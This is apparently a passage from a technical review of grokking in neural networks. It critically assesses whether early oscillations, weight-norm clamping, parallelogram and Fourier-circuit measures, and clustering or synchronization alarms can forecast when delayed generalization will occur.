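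Slingshots can still come with better generalization. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on modular division without weight decay, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes push the network towards flatter solutions that generalize better. Barron and colleagues offer a different explanation for networks that normalize their features before the output layer and have no weight decay. In these networks, a spike increases the weight norm without changing the logits, which makes later steps smaller relative to the weights, much like lowering the learning rate. No experiment has decisively tested either explanation yet. A spike can come before a gain or a loss in test accuracy, depending on the network and its regularization.

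These findings also make it unlikely that the early oscillations are slingshots. Rounding can trigger a slingshot only after the training loss has fallen to about 10^(−7). In the example run of Notsawo and colleagues, the loss starts near 4.6, and the network fits its training data only near the end of the 400-step window. The evidence linking slingshots to generalization therefore gives little support to a forecast from the first 400 steps.

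### Whether the signal adds anything to the settings

Early oscillations could still predict generalization even if the proposed explanation is wrong. This is hard to judge mainly because both maps have learning rate and weight decay as their axes. These settings affect the loss curve from the first steps and also whether a network generalizes, so many quantities that vary with them could produce a similar map.

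Suppose, for example, that activity depended only on the learning rate, and that all runs with a learning rate below 0.001 generalized and no others did. A threshold on activity would then classify every run correctly, but so would a threshold on the learning rate, which the experimenter knows before training. Training each network for 400 steps to measure activity would not improve the prediction.

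An experimenter could rule this out by keeping the settings fixed and changing the random seed. Manir and Rupa's two-layer network would be a good test case because its grokking time varied widely across five seeds. If early activity ranked those seeds correctly by grokking time, it would contain information that the settings lack. With runs at many different settings, an experimenter could instead predict grokking time from learning rate and weight decay alone, then check whether adding early activity reduces the errors on held-out runs. Notsawo and colleagues report neither comparison.

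Some of the failures in the accuracy map may also be easy to predict. A network with too high a learning rate or weight decay may never fit its training data, as happened to Manir and Rupa's MLPs at the two highest weight decays. Such a network has low test accuracy at step 10,000, which could probably be predicted from its training accuracy at step 400 without a Fourier transform. It is harder to predict which networks will generalize among those that have memorized their training data, and the paper gives no separate result for these networks.

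The successful runs are also a mixed group, because they include every run that generalized, however short its delay. If most of them generalized quickly, the oscillations may be a sign of fast learning, and an experimenter looking for long delays would want the opposite signal.

The failures are also censored at step 10,000. A map of Manir and Rupa's transformer runs drawn at that step would probably show almost all of them as failures, though partly because those runs use a smaller training fraction, which lengthens the delay. The Notsawo paper's other stopping rule, based on its power law in the training fraction, would stop runs even earlier. When half of the data is used for training, the limit is about 2,500 steps, which would cut off even the paper's own example run.

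However, censoring probably does not explain the overall pattern in the accuracy map. Small learning rates and weak weight decay usually delay grokking, so an early cut-off should make more of those runs look like failures. Yet Notsawo and colleagues found the most generalization at those settings. With a longer limit, the contrast in their map might therefore have been stronger, or some of the apparent failures elsewhere on the grid might have generalized.

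Extending the runs alone would not produce a forecast of the delay, because the accuracy map doesn't record when each network generalized. A run that reaches 100% at step 2,000 looks the same as one that reaches it at step 9,000. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) calls the method "a scalar whether-classifier" because it reduces the curve to one number and uses that number to predict whether the network will generalize. Howe also objects that earlier work on warning signals, including this method, never scored the signals as forecasts, with lead times and a controlled false-alarm rate. The preprint uses the oscillation feature as one of its baselines, but no one appears to have published an independent replication of the original maps.

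## Experiments that hold or change the weight norm

In many grokking runs with weight decay, the weight norm falls during the delay, so it is a natural quantity to use for predicting when the delay will end. In their first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues forecast the delay as the time the squared norm V takes to decay from its value at memorization to a threshold, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of those two values. If the norm controls the delay, this forecast should still work when the training recipe changes. If the norm and generalization are linked only because both depend on weight decay, a new recipe can change one without the other, and the forecast will fail. To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to change the norm directly.

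The idea that the weight norm controls the delay comes largely from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). It proposes that a network starts with a large norm and drifts slowly towards a smaller one at which it generalizes. According to the summary in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), setting the norm directly should then shorten or remove the delay. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Paper summary: Omnigrok*, an *Omnigrok* co-author agreed that simply fixing the norm sounds too easy to work on every task.

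### The norm at which networks grok when left alone

The most detailed test is a 2026 clamp study by Truong and colleagues, which is a preprint. They trained a two-layer MLP without normalization on addition modulo 59, using AdamW, and defined the grokking time as the first step at which test accuracy reached 90%. The norm rose while the network memorized, peaked near step 340, and then fell under weight decay, and the network grokked during this fall.

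At a weight decay of 1, the weight norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction went from 30% to 65%, a variation of 1–2%. At a weight decay of 3, it stayed within 1% of 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time changed sevenfold. Manir and Rupa found more variation, 14.5% across five networks of the same width.

The norm at grokking shifted with weight decay. It was about 63 at λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3, so networks on this task did not have to reach a norm of 55 before they could generalize. The norm at grokking also grew with the modulus, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

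### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tested whether the norm matters by clamping it after memorization. At every step, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking. Each clamped run had the same initial weights, training data and early history as its control. The table gives the median grokking time over 16 seeds at a training fraction of 40% and a weight decay of 1.

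| ρ | Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a requirement. The time they took rose steeply with the norm, roughly as

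T_grok ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Moving ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 therefore multiplies the grokking time by e^(7.5 × 0.30), or about 9.5. The measured ratio at the lowest learning rate is 9.0. The 19-fold effect in the abstract is for the wider range from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30. The exponential would give a factor of 29 over that range, but the growth slows near the top. A finer sweep at the lowest learning rate followed the exponential up to ρ = 1.25.

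The law fits less well at higher learning rates. Under an exponential law, equal increases in ρ multiply the time by the same factor, but at η = 0.008 the time only doubles between ρ = 0.85 and 1, then rises more than sixfold between 1 and 1.15. The learning rate also has a somewhat larger effect than the twofold one Truong and colleagues report, since an eightfold increase shortens the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

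They repeated the clamp on other moduli and found exponents of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07 at p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. A single exponent of 7.5 fits all four well, and they attribute the steady decline to noise. With only four moduli, they can't exclude a slow drift in the exponent at larger moduli. At p = 31, the network didn't grok within the allotted steps when they held the norm at ρ = 0.85, which suggests that a norm can also be too small for the task.

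The clamped networks generalized with almost no effective weight decay, because weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the clamp immediately scales them back up. According to the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, this may be possible because a generalizing circuit lowers the training loss further than a memorizing one with the same norm. At a large norm, memorization already brings the loss close to zero, so switching to the generalizing circuit reduces it less. This would explain why a higher norm lengthens the delay, but not why α should be 7.5. Truong and colleagues leave the derivation of the exponent to future work.

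### Is the clamp just another form of regularization?

The runs at ρ = 1 control for any disturbance from rescaling the weights at every step, because they undergo the same rescaling at the usual norm. They grokked at about the same time as free runs, so the effect depends on the norm at which the network is held.

A low clamp might also just have the same effect as strong weight decay. To check, Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decays from 1 to 8. Stronger weight decay gave a lower norm at grokking and a shorter delay, and the runs clamped below ρ = 1 fell on the same curve. Truong and colleagues accept that these clamps are indistinguishable from stronger regularization.

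They claim, more boldly, that no weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm runs clamped above ρ = 1. Their comparison doesn't support this, because it includes no weight decay below 1. Their free networks at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, which matches the clamp at ρ = 1.15. Weak weight decay may therefore reproduce part of the delay above ρ = 1 as well.

### One-time changes wash out

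A single change to the norm has little effect on grokking time because the optimizer soon brings the norm back to where it would otherwise have been. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to values of ρ between 0.70 and 1.30, and then let training continue without constraining the norm, the median grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control. When they instead held the norm at values of ρ between 0.90 and 1.15, the median time varied 7.3-fold. Networks that started with unusually small weights also returned to the usual norm and grokked at the usual time.

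The first-passage paper contains a similar test on a one-layer transformer. Truong and colleagues multiplied all its weights by 0.9 at memorization, which cut V by 19%. Their formula divides the logarithm of the ratio between V at memorization and its threshold by 2κηλ, so this cut should have saved

ln(1/0.81) / (2κηλ) ≈ 420 steps

with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and κ = 0.25, their correction for the slower decay of the norm under AdamW. Instead, the median delay grew by 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. The predicted saving lies just outside that interval, but the test used only three seeds.

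Their explanation is that the weights also have to change direction, which takes time of its own. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. In this view, the norm is a good measure of progress toward grokking in ordinary training because the norm and the direction change together, but rescaling the weights doesn't make the direction change faster.

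### Frozen norms and fixed step budgets

Truong and colleagues also froze the norm at its memorization value in three runs of the same transformer and switched off weight decay at memorization in three others. None of the six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three controls grokked after about 2,000 to 4,000. They conclude that a shrinking norm is necessary for grokking.

The result of 0 of 6 against 3 of 3 is weaker than it looks because it pools two different interventions and every run stopped at step 30,000. That is only about ten times the usual grokking time, so a delay past that step would look the same as prevention. The frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the 48 to 50 at which the controls grokked. In the clamp study, a norm only 30% above the usual value lengthened the grokking time almost sevenfold. The runs without weight decay are also hard to interpret, because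 Power and colleagues' original division run had no weight decay and barely improved before step 100,000.

However, the six runs don't appear to have been close to grokking. By the end, their weights had turned only about 10 to 13 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47 degrees at grokking in the controls. Freezing the norm clearly slowed whatever leads to generalization, but the experiment can't show whether freezing stopped that process entirely.

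The delay law shows how easily a step limit creates this illusion. For the MLP at the lowest learning rate, T_grok passes a limit B when

ρ = 1 + ln(B / 4,077) / 7.5

A limit of B = 20,000 steps gives ρ ≈ 1.21, so any run held at a higher norm would seem never to grok. This limit at first misled Truong and colleagues. They later repeated the runs at ρ = 1.30 with a limit of 160,000 steps, and every seed grokked before step 47,000.

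### Other networks and tasks

In the clamp study, Truong and colleagues also tested a one-layer attention model without normalization. Its median grokking time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at ρ = 1 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. This is a 103-fold increase, compared with about ninefold for the MLP over the same range. The attention model's exponent is 15.45, about twice the MLP's. A 5% error in the held norm would change the forecast by about 45% for the MLP but more than double it for the attention model. A forecaster therefore has to measure the exponent separately for each architecture.

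The pattern does not hold with LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the network's answers almost unchanged. In the attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which comes after the final LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, stayed within 3–5%. Even holding that norm above its usual value lengthened the delay at most about twofold, and holding other groups of weights had a similar effect. Most transformers use some form of normalization, so the exponential law may not apply to them.

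Truong and colleagues also tried sparse parity, in which the network must find a few relevant bits in a longer string and report whether their sum is odd or even. The norm at grokking varied by only about 3% over a fourfold range of learning rates, but it drifted with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm had the same effect as changing weight decay in both directions. They suggest that parity has many solutions with different norms, while modular addition has nearly one. The difference may also arise because their comparison on modular addition left out weak weight decay.

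In the first-passage paper, the same team found no delay on a sparse parity task with 20 bits, three of them relevant. Training and test accuracy both reached 99% within 100 steps, and the weight norm grew. So the task alone doesn't determine whether there is a delay for the norm to control.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Several studies report grokking without any fall in the norm. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The initial weights were eight times their usual size, a setting taken from Omnigrok that produces grokking on images. In the standard setup, the norm fell as the network grokked. Golechha then changed the loss L to

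L′ = L − δ Σ w²

which rewards larger weights. With δ = 2 × 10^(−10), the network still grokked while its norm kept rising.

This is good evidence that the norm doesn't have to fall, although it comes from one value of δ that Golechha found by manual search. It doesn't establish that the norm has no causal role, because Golechha doesn't measure whether the rising norm changed the delay. Truong and colleagues describe the work as showing grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, but Golechha's settings include a weight decay of 0.01, and the norm fell in the film-review run.

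Golechha proposes three other quantities to track:

- activation sparsity, the share of a layer's activations below a threshold, which leveled off just before grokking
- weight entropy, −Σ |w| log |w|, which dropped sharply as the network generalized, whether the norm was rising or falling
- local circuit complexity, the change in the network's output probabilities after someone sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero

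Golechha compares them with test accuracy only in plots and reports no correlation coefficients or lead times, so their value for forecasting is unknown. In another experiment, Golechha eliminated the delay by adding dropout, which randomly switched off 30% of units during training.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports a simpler counterexample. Networks trained on modular addition and subtraction using Adam without weight decay grokked even though their weight norm increased throughout training, so a forecasting method that waits for the norm to fall would not have predicted it.

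Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, explain why the weight norm can be a misleading signal. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the L2 norm, the ‖W‖ that other studies track. They replaced it with a penalty on either the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), which favors solutions with many zeros, or the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank weight matrices. Both penalties produced grokking in an MLP on addition modulo 97. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose while the network generalized.

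They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent first fits the training data and then needs on the order of 1/(ηλ) further steps to minimize the penalty, where λ is now the strength of the chosen penalty. These further steps are the grokking delay only if the solutions that the penalty favors also generalize. Other penalties give the same scaling, so the familiar dependence on learning rate and weight decay is not evidence that the L2 norm is special.

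One of their examples shows that the norm can fall without generalization when the penalty favors the wrong solutions. The task is to recover a list of numbers, mostly zeros, from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. With an L1 penalty, gradient descent fits the measurements early and finds the correct list much later. With only an L2 penalty and large initial values, the norm falls and the error changes abruptly, but the recovered list is still wrong. Someone using a norm clock, meaning a forecast based on how fast the norm decays, could predict the time of that change correctly and still mistake it for generalization.

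### Changing the delay by other routes

Two networks with the same norm can also have different delays. Minegishi and colleagues (2023) trained sparse subnetworks, which keep only some of a network's weights. According to Truong and colleagues, these generalized faster than dense networks with the same norm. This is compatible with the delay law, which applies to different norms within one architecture, but it means the norm alone isn't enough to forecast the delay.

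According to Truong and colleagues' summary, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the transition is driven by the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. The same step turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so raising the norm slows learning at the same learning rate. If this were the whole effect, raising the norm by 35%, from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, would act like lowering the learning rate by 26%. In the clamp study, halving the learning rate multiplied the grokking time by at most 1.6, while this increase in the norm multiplied it by at least nine. Assuming that AdamW's steps grow in proportion to the learning rate, the relative step size explains only a small part of the norm's effect in that MLP.

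The effective learning rate is a more plausible explanation for networks with LayerNorm. The scale of the weights before a LayerNorm hardly changes the network's outputs, so it affects training mainly through the relative size of the updates. Clamping has a much weaker effect in those networks, which fits this explanation.

Constraining a network's representations can also change the delay. Truong and colleagues report that a transformer grokked modular addition more than 20 times sooner when Yıldırım (2026) confined its internal activity to a sphere. They attribute the speed-up to the loss of the usual gap between a high memorizing norm and a low generalizing norm. But the constraint also limits the solutions available to the network, so the speed-up can't be credited to the norm alone.

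### When to trust a norm clock

A clock fitted to free training forecasts grokking too late or too early when an experimenter holds the norm fixed, depending on the value chosen. In the clamped MLP at ρ = 1.15 and the lowest learning rate, the norm never falls to its usual value at grokking, so the clock would forecast an endless delay, but the network groks near step 13,400. At ρ = 0.85, the norm is already below that value, so the clock would forecast immediate grokking, but the network takes about 1,500 steps. An alarm triggered when the norm crosses a threshold would fail in the same way.

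The weight norm can still predict the delay without controlling it. The first-passage formula gave fairly accurate forecasts for held-out runs of a transformer with LayerNorm, although the clamp study found that no single norm has much control over the delay in such a network. AdamW and weight decay drove both the norm and generalization in those runs, so the two changed together. Norm-based forecasts are reasonable for new learning rates and moderate changes in weight decay, as long as the task and architecture stay the same and the norm can fall freely. With an L1 penalty or no weight decay, the norm may rise throughout the run, in which case it gives no usable forecast.

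Before using the clock with a new recipe, an experimenter can let a few runs grok and compare their norms at grokking. If the norms differ widely, the clock has no stable end point. Even a stable value needs remeasuring after a large change in weight decay. The first-passage formula uses one threshold for all weight decays, but in the clamp study the norm at grokking fell from 63 to 49 as λ rose from 0.3 to 3. If the formula's threshold moved by the same proportion, the forecast at η = 0.001 and λ = 1 would change by about 1,000 steps, not counting the direct effect of λ on the speed of decay.

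## Measurements of representations and circuits during the delay

Some researchers have tried to directly measure what a network has learned, which the weight norm does not show, by looking for the structure of the task inside the network while test accuracy is still flat. If this structure builds up gradually, the amount present might indicate how much of the delay remains. The loss or accuracy on test examples is the obvious alternative predictor, especially when a measure of structure also needs the test answers.

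### Counting parallelograms

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues began *Towards Understanding Grokking* with a toy network that learns ordinary addition. It represents each number i by an embedding E_i, a list of trainable values. To add i and j, it sums their embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small MLP that produces the answer. The decoder receives only E_i + E_j, so it must give the same answer for any two pairs whose embeddings have the same sum.

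Suppose the network has learned from its training data that 6 + 8 = 14. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, it will also answer 5 + 9 correctly, even if it has never seen that pair. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

RQI = parallelograms present / parallelograms possible

A parallelogram is possible when two different pairs of numbers have the same correct sum. The numbers 0 to 3 allow three parallelograms, because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The table shows the calculation of the index for embeddings with a single value each.

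| Embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 | RQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1, 7 | 1 and 8 | 7 and 5 | 11 and 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 1 |

Evenly spaced embeddings score 1, and random ones almost always score 0. Liu and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that a network's parallelograms should allow, and it closely matched the actual accuracy across training fractions. This is good evidence that the parallelograms explain why the toy network generalizes, but it doesn't show that they give early warning, because an experimenter could get the same information about current accuracy from a test set. Computing the index also requires knowing which pairs have equal sums, which amounts to knowing the test answers.

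### From an eigenvalue to a learning time

Liu and colleagues then asked how quickly the embeddings become evenly spaced. They replaced the real training loss with a simpler "effective loss" that ignores the decoder and penalizes parallelograms that fail to close:

ℓ_eff = (1 / (Z·N)) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

The sum covers the N parallelograms for which both pairs are in the training data, and Z = Σ |E_k|² keeps the embeddings from lowering the loss just by shrinking. If R lists the embeddings and H is the Hessian of this loss with Z held constant, training with very small steps gives

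dR/dt = −HR, so R(t) = Σ a_i v_i e^(−λ_i t)

Each v_i is a pattern in the spacing of the embeddings that decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ_i. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching evenly spaced embeddings leaves them evenly spaced. The pattern with the next smallest eigenvalue, λ_3, takes longest to disappear. It shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(λ_3 η) steps, where η is the learning rate of the embeddings.

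The numbers 0 to 3 give ten pairs to learn. The table shows the formula's results for η = 0.001 and embeddings scaled to unit variance.

| Training pairs | Parallelograms | λ_3 | 1/(λ_3 η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 1.00 | 1,000 steps |
| All except 2 + 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1,450 steps |
| All except 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | 1 | 0 | never |

In the last row, the training data no longer force the embeddings to be evenly spaced. The values 0, 1, 3 and 4 satisfy the one remaining constraint, but the network cannot infer 2 + 2 from them. The theory thus explains why more data shortens the delay and why too little data prevents generalization. For the numbers 0 to 9, it predicts a threshold of about 40% of the 55 pairs, and trained networks started to reach an RQI of 0.95 at about the same fraction.

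The forecast needs only the list of training pairs and the learning rate, so an experimenter can make it before training, but its accuracy is limited. Liu and colleagues describe the agreement with real training times as qualitative, and they are inconsistent about the constant factor. The text uses 1/(λ_3 η), the plot comparing theory with experiment uses half of that, and the embeddings in their example take about three times as long to settle.

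The theory also predicts how long the embeddings take to organize, which is not the same as the grokking delay. It assumes a decoder that already fits the training data and never gives two different inputs the same output. But in the paper's phase diagrams, the delay depends heavily on how fast the decoder learns compared with the embeddings, and the formula has no term for this.

The RQI also assumes that pairs with the same sum form parallelograms, which can fail on modular addition, where networks tend to arrange the numbers in a circle. On a clock face of radius 1, the positions of 1 and 5 add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing at 3 o'clock, while those of 2 and 4 add up to an arrow of length 1.73 in the same direction. A decoder that reads only the direction would correctly treat 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 as equal, but the RQI wouldn't count a parallelogram because the lengths differ. Liu and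 colleagues suggest measuring distance as the decoder "sees" it, but don't develop such an index. In their transformer trained on addition modulo 53, two-dimensional projections of the embeddings showed no structure after memorization, and the circle appeared only when the network generalized perfectly.

### The Fourier circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a transformer does with such circles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and examined its weights after it had grokked. The network turns each input into waves, sin(2πka/113) and cos(2πka/113), for a few whole-number frequencies k. It combines the waves for a and b using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. The logit it gives to each possible answer c is then roughly

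logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and this formula explained 95% of the variation in its logits.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates right answers from wrong ones. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on frequency 14. If all five frequencies count equally, the same answer scores 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

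Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on these frequencies by deleting parts of its logits. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They then applied the same deletions to saved copies of the network from earlier in training, which gave them two measures of progress:

- restricted loss, the loss when only the key frequencies remain, which falls as the generalizing circuit becomes able to solve the task alone
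- excluded loss, the loss on the training data without the key frequencies, which rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers

The two losses show changes during the plateau that the ordinary losses do not. Each training step used the full training set, so one epoch in the paper is one step.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
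| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In this account, the network builds the generalizing circuit over 8,000 steps, but the memorized solution still causes errors on test examples. Test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes that solution.

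Here an internal measure clearly moves before the test loss. Excluded loss doesn't need test labels, because it is computed only on the training examples. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network. Networks can settle on different frequencies, so an experimenter watching a new run would not know which ones to delete. Even with the right frequencies, an experimenter who saw the circuit starting to form at step 2,000 could not tell from this that it would keep forming until step 9,400. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for predicting when the transition will come.

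### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Gradual change during a plateau also occurs in tasks other than modular addition. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, where the label depends on a few bits among many. Knowing only some of these bits doesn't help predict the label, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, as if the network had been guessing combinations until it found the right one.

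Barak and colleagues show that gradient descent steadily strengthens the weights on the relevant bits because the gradient is larger for those weights, a difference they call a Fourier gap. They therefore argue that training makes gradual progress rather than searching at random. This matters for forecasting because, in a random search with the same chance of success at every step, the time already spent waiting would not help predict how much longer the delay would last.

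A single neuron can show the effect. Suppose it has five inputs, each −1 or 1, all its weights are 1, and it outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is the product of the first two inputs, x_1·x_2. When training rewards agreement between output and label, the push on weight i is x_1·x_2·x_i if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all input combinations, this push is 0.1875 for each of the two relevant inputs and −0.0625 for each of the other three. The relevant weights are therefore pushed three times as hard from the first step, although the neuron is still far from solving the task.

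This progress is invisible in the loss, so measuring it could in principle give warning when the test loss cannot. But tracking the relevant weights directly requires knowing which bits are relevant, and that is already the solution to the task. The main experiments also differ from grokking in that they draw fresh examples throughout training, so the network has no fixed training set to memorize, and training and test loss stay flat together.

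### An alarm based on how answers cluster

Two preprints from 2026 look for measures that an experimenter could use without first taking apart a finished network. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the network's activations just before the output layer and groups test examples by their correct answers. With the average activation for each answer as its centroid,

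ILDR = mean squared distance between centroids / mean squared distance of examples from their own centroid

The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together or when examples with different answers move apart. An alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. If the centroids stayed in place, the examples would be about 37% closer to them at that threshold.

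The main test used a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97, with 30% of the data and eight seeds. The alarm came before 95% test accuracy in every run, with a mean lead time of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on a 25% fall in the weight norm came 450 steps late on average. An alarm based on a running average of the gradient was about 2,000 steps early on some seeds and more than 4,000 steps late on others.

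Golwala chose the thresholds on a separate seed, which is good practice, but every run in the comparison grokked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Most of the other results come from one seed per setting, including the largest lead time, 14,800 steps on multiplication in S5. On that task the weight-norm and gradient alarms also fired more than 12,000 steps before grokking.

The lead disappeared with more training data. At a training fraction of 40% the alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50% it came exactly when the network grokked. Golwala suggests that, with plentiful data, the network reorganizes and generalizes at almost the same time. A simpler explanation is that the alarm rule measures its baseline at step 3,000 and those two runs grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the rule could not have given a useful warning.

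The alarm may help predict when a run will grok, but the evidence is thin. In the eight main runs, forecasting grokking 950 steps after the alarm gives errors with a standard deviation of 250 steps, compared with about 470 for always predicting the average grokking time. However, the 950 steps come from the same eight runs. Golwala's early-stopping experiment adds five more runs, apparently at the same settings. On those, the alarm-based forecast is off by 490 steps on average, compared with 520 for always predicting 5,100 steps, the average grokking time in the first eight runs.

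Watching test accuracy would probably have worked about as well. Golwala recorded it 200 steps after the alarm in the same five runs, and it was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%; guessing gets about 1%. An alarm set at 5% test accuracy would have fired at most 200 steps after the ILDR alarm, and possibly before it. It would use the same labels and take much less computation. Computing ILDR on 1,000 examples takes about as long as 25 training steps, and doing this every 100 steps adds 41% to the training time.

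Golwala also used the alarm to trigger changes in the training settings. Cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 when the alarm fired delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average over three seeds. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalization. But weaker weight decay delays grokking in many experiments, and Golwala didn't try the same cut at other times, so the result doesn't show that making the cut at the alarm mattered.

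The 2025 conference paper *Jacobian Alignment Explains Grokking and Centroid Alignment Identifies It* proposes a related measure of how well the network's Jacobian lines up with the training data. The Jacobian describes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The paper also offers a simplified version, called centroid alignment, for tracking the stages of training.

### An alarm based on neurons that share a frequency

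Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, tried to detect a Fourier circuit without knowing its frequencies in advance. The method averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then finds the frequency that best describes how this average varies from answer to answer. If s is the largest share of neurons with the same dominant frequency, the frequency synchronization degree is

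FSD = (s − c) / (1 − c), with c = 1/⌊p/2⌋

where p is the modulus and c is the share expected if the neurons were spread evenly over all frequencies. The score is 1 when every neuron has the same dominant frequency. An alarm at 0.80 requires about 80% of the neurons to agree.

That definition of a circuit is demanding. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had grokked perfectly using five frequencies, but it would score only about 0.19 if its neurons were divided evenly among them. The method also requires the correct answer for every input it averages over, including test inputs.

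The first version of the preprint reported that FSD reached 0.80 between 500 and 3,000 steps before grokking in all nine addition runs, and 1,722 steps before on average. It called FSD the earliest available predictor of the circuit and claimed causal evidence from branches of one run, in which Sivasankar raised the weight decay λ from 1 to 2 or 3 at step 1,000. The remaining delay fell from 3,000 steps to 1,500 and 1,000, in exact proportion to 1/λ.

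Sivasankar has since replaced this version with a revision, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, and withdrawn both claims. The intervention had changed weight decay, not synchronization, so it could not show that synchronization causes grokking. The original significance test was uninformative because shuffling the dominant frequencies among the neurons leaves the share of neurons at each frequency unchanged, so every shuffle gave the same score as the real network. The revision no longer relies on the addition results.

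It reports 180 new runs instead, with 20 seeds on each of nine tasks. Three tasks are multiplication with different moduli, and six are operations in finite groups, such as S5. The revised alarm requires a score above 0.50 for 500 steps, and a comparison with untrained networks replaces the old test. On multiplication, the alarm still came before 95% test accuracy, by an average of 1,960 steps at modulus 59, 1,237 at modulus 97 and 405 at modulus 113.

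Memorization also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than synchronization's on every task. Sivasankar concludes that a lead over grokking is weak evidence for any measure, because anything that changes while the network fits its training data will also come before grokking. Runs that synchronize early tend only weakly to grok early, with a within-task rank correlation of 0.18 pooled over all nine tasks. This correlation is a better test of synchronization than its lead over grokking.

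The middle column of the table gives the standard deviation of the grokking time across seeds, and the right column gives the standard deviation of the gap between synchronization and grokking.

| Task | Spread of grokking time (steps) | Spread of gap after synchronization (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 549 | 1,110 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 289 | 1,124 |
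| S5 | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| D16 (symmetries of a 16-sided polygon) | 3,377 | 3,267 |

A forecaster who waits for synchronization and adds the average gap would do worse than one who always predicts the average grokking time on all nine tasks except D16. Sivasankar suggests that the remaining delay depends on how fast weight decay removes the memorized solution, which a measure of agreement between neurons can't detect. This fits the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues describe.

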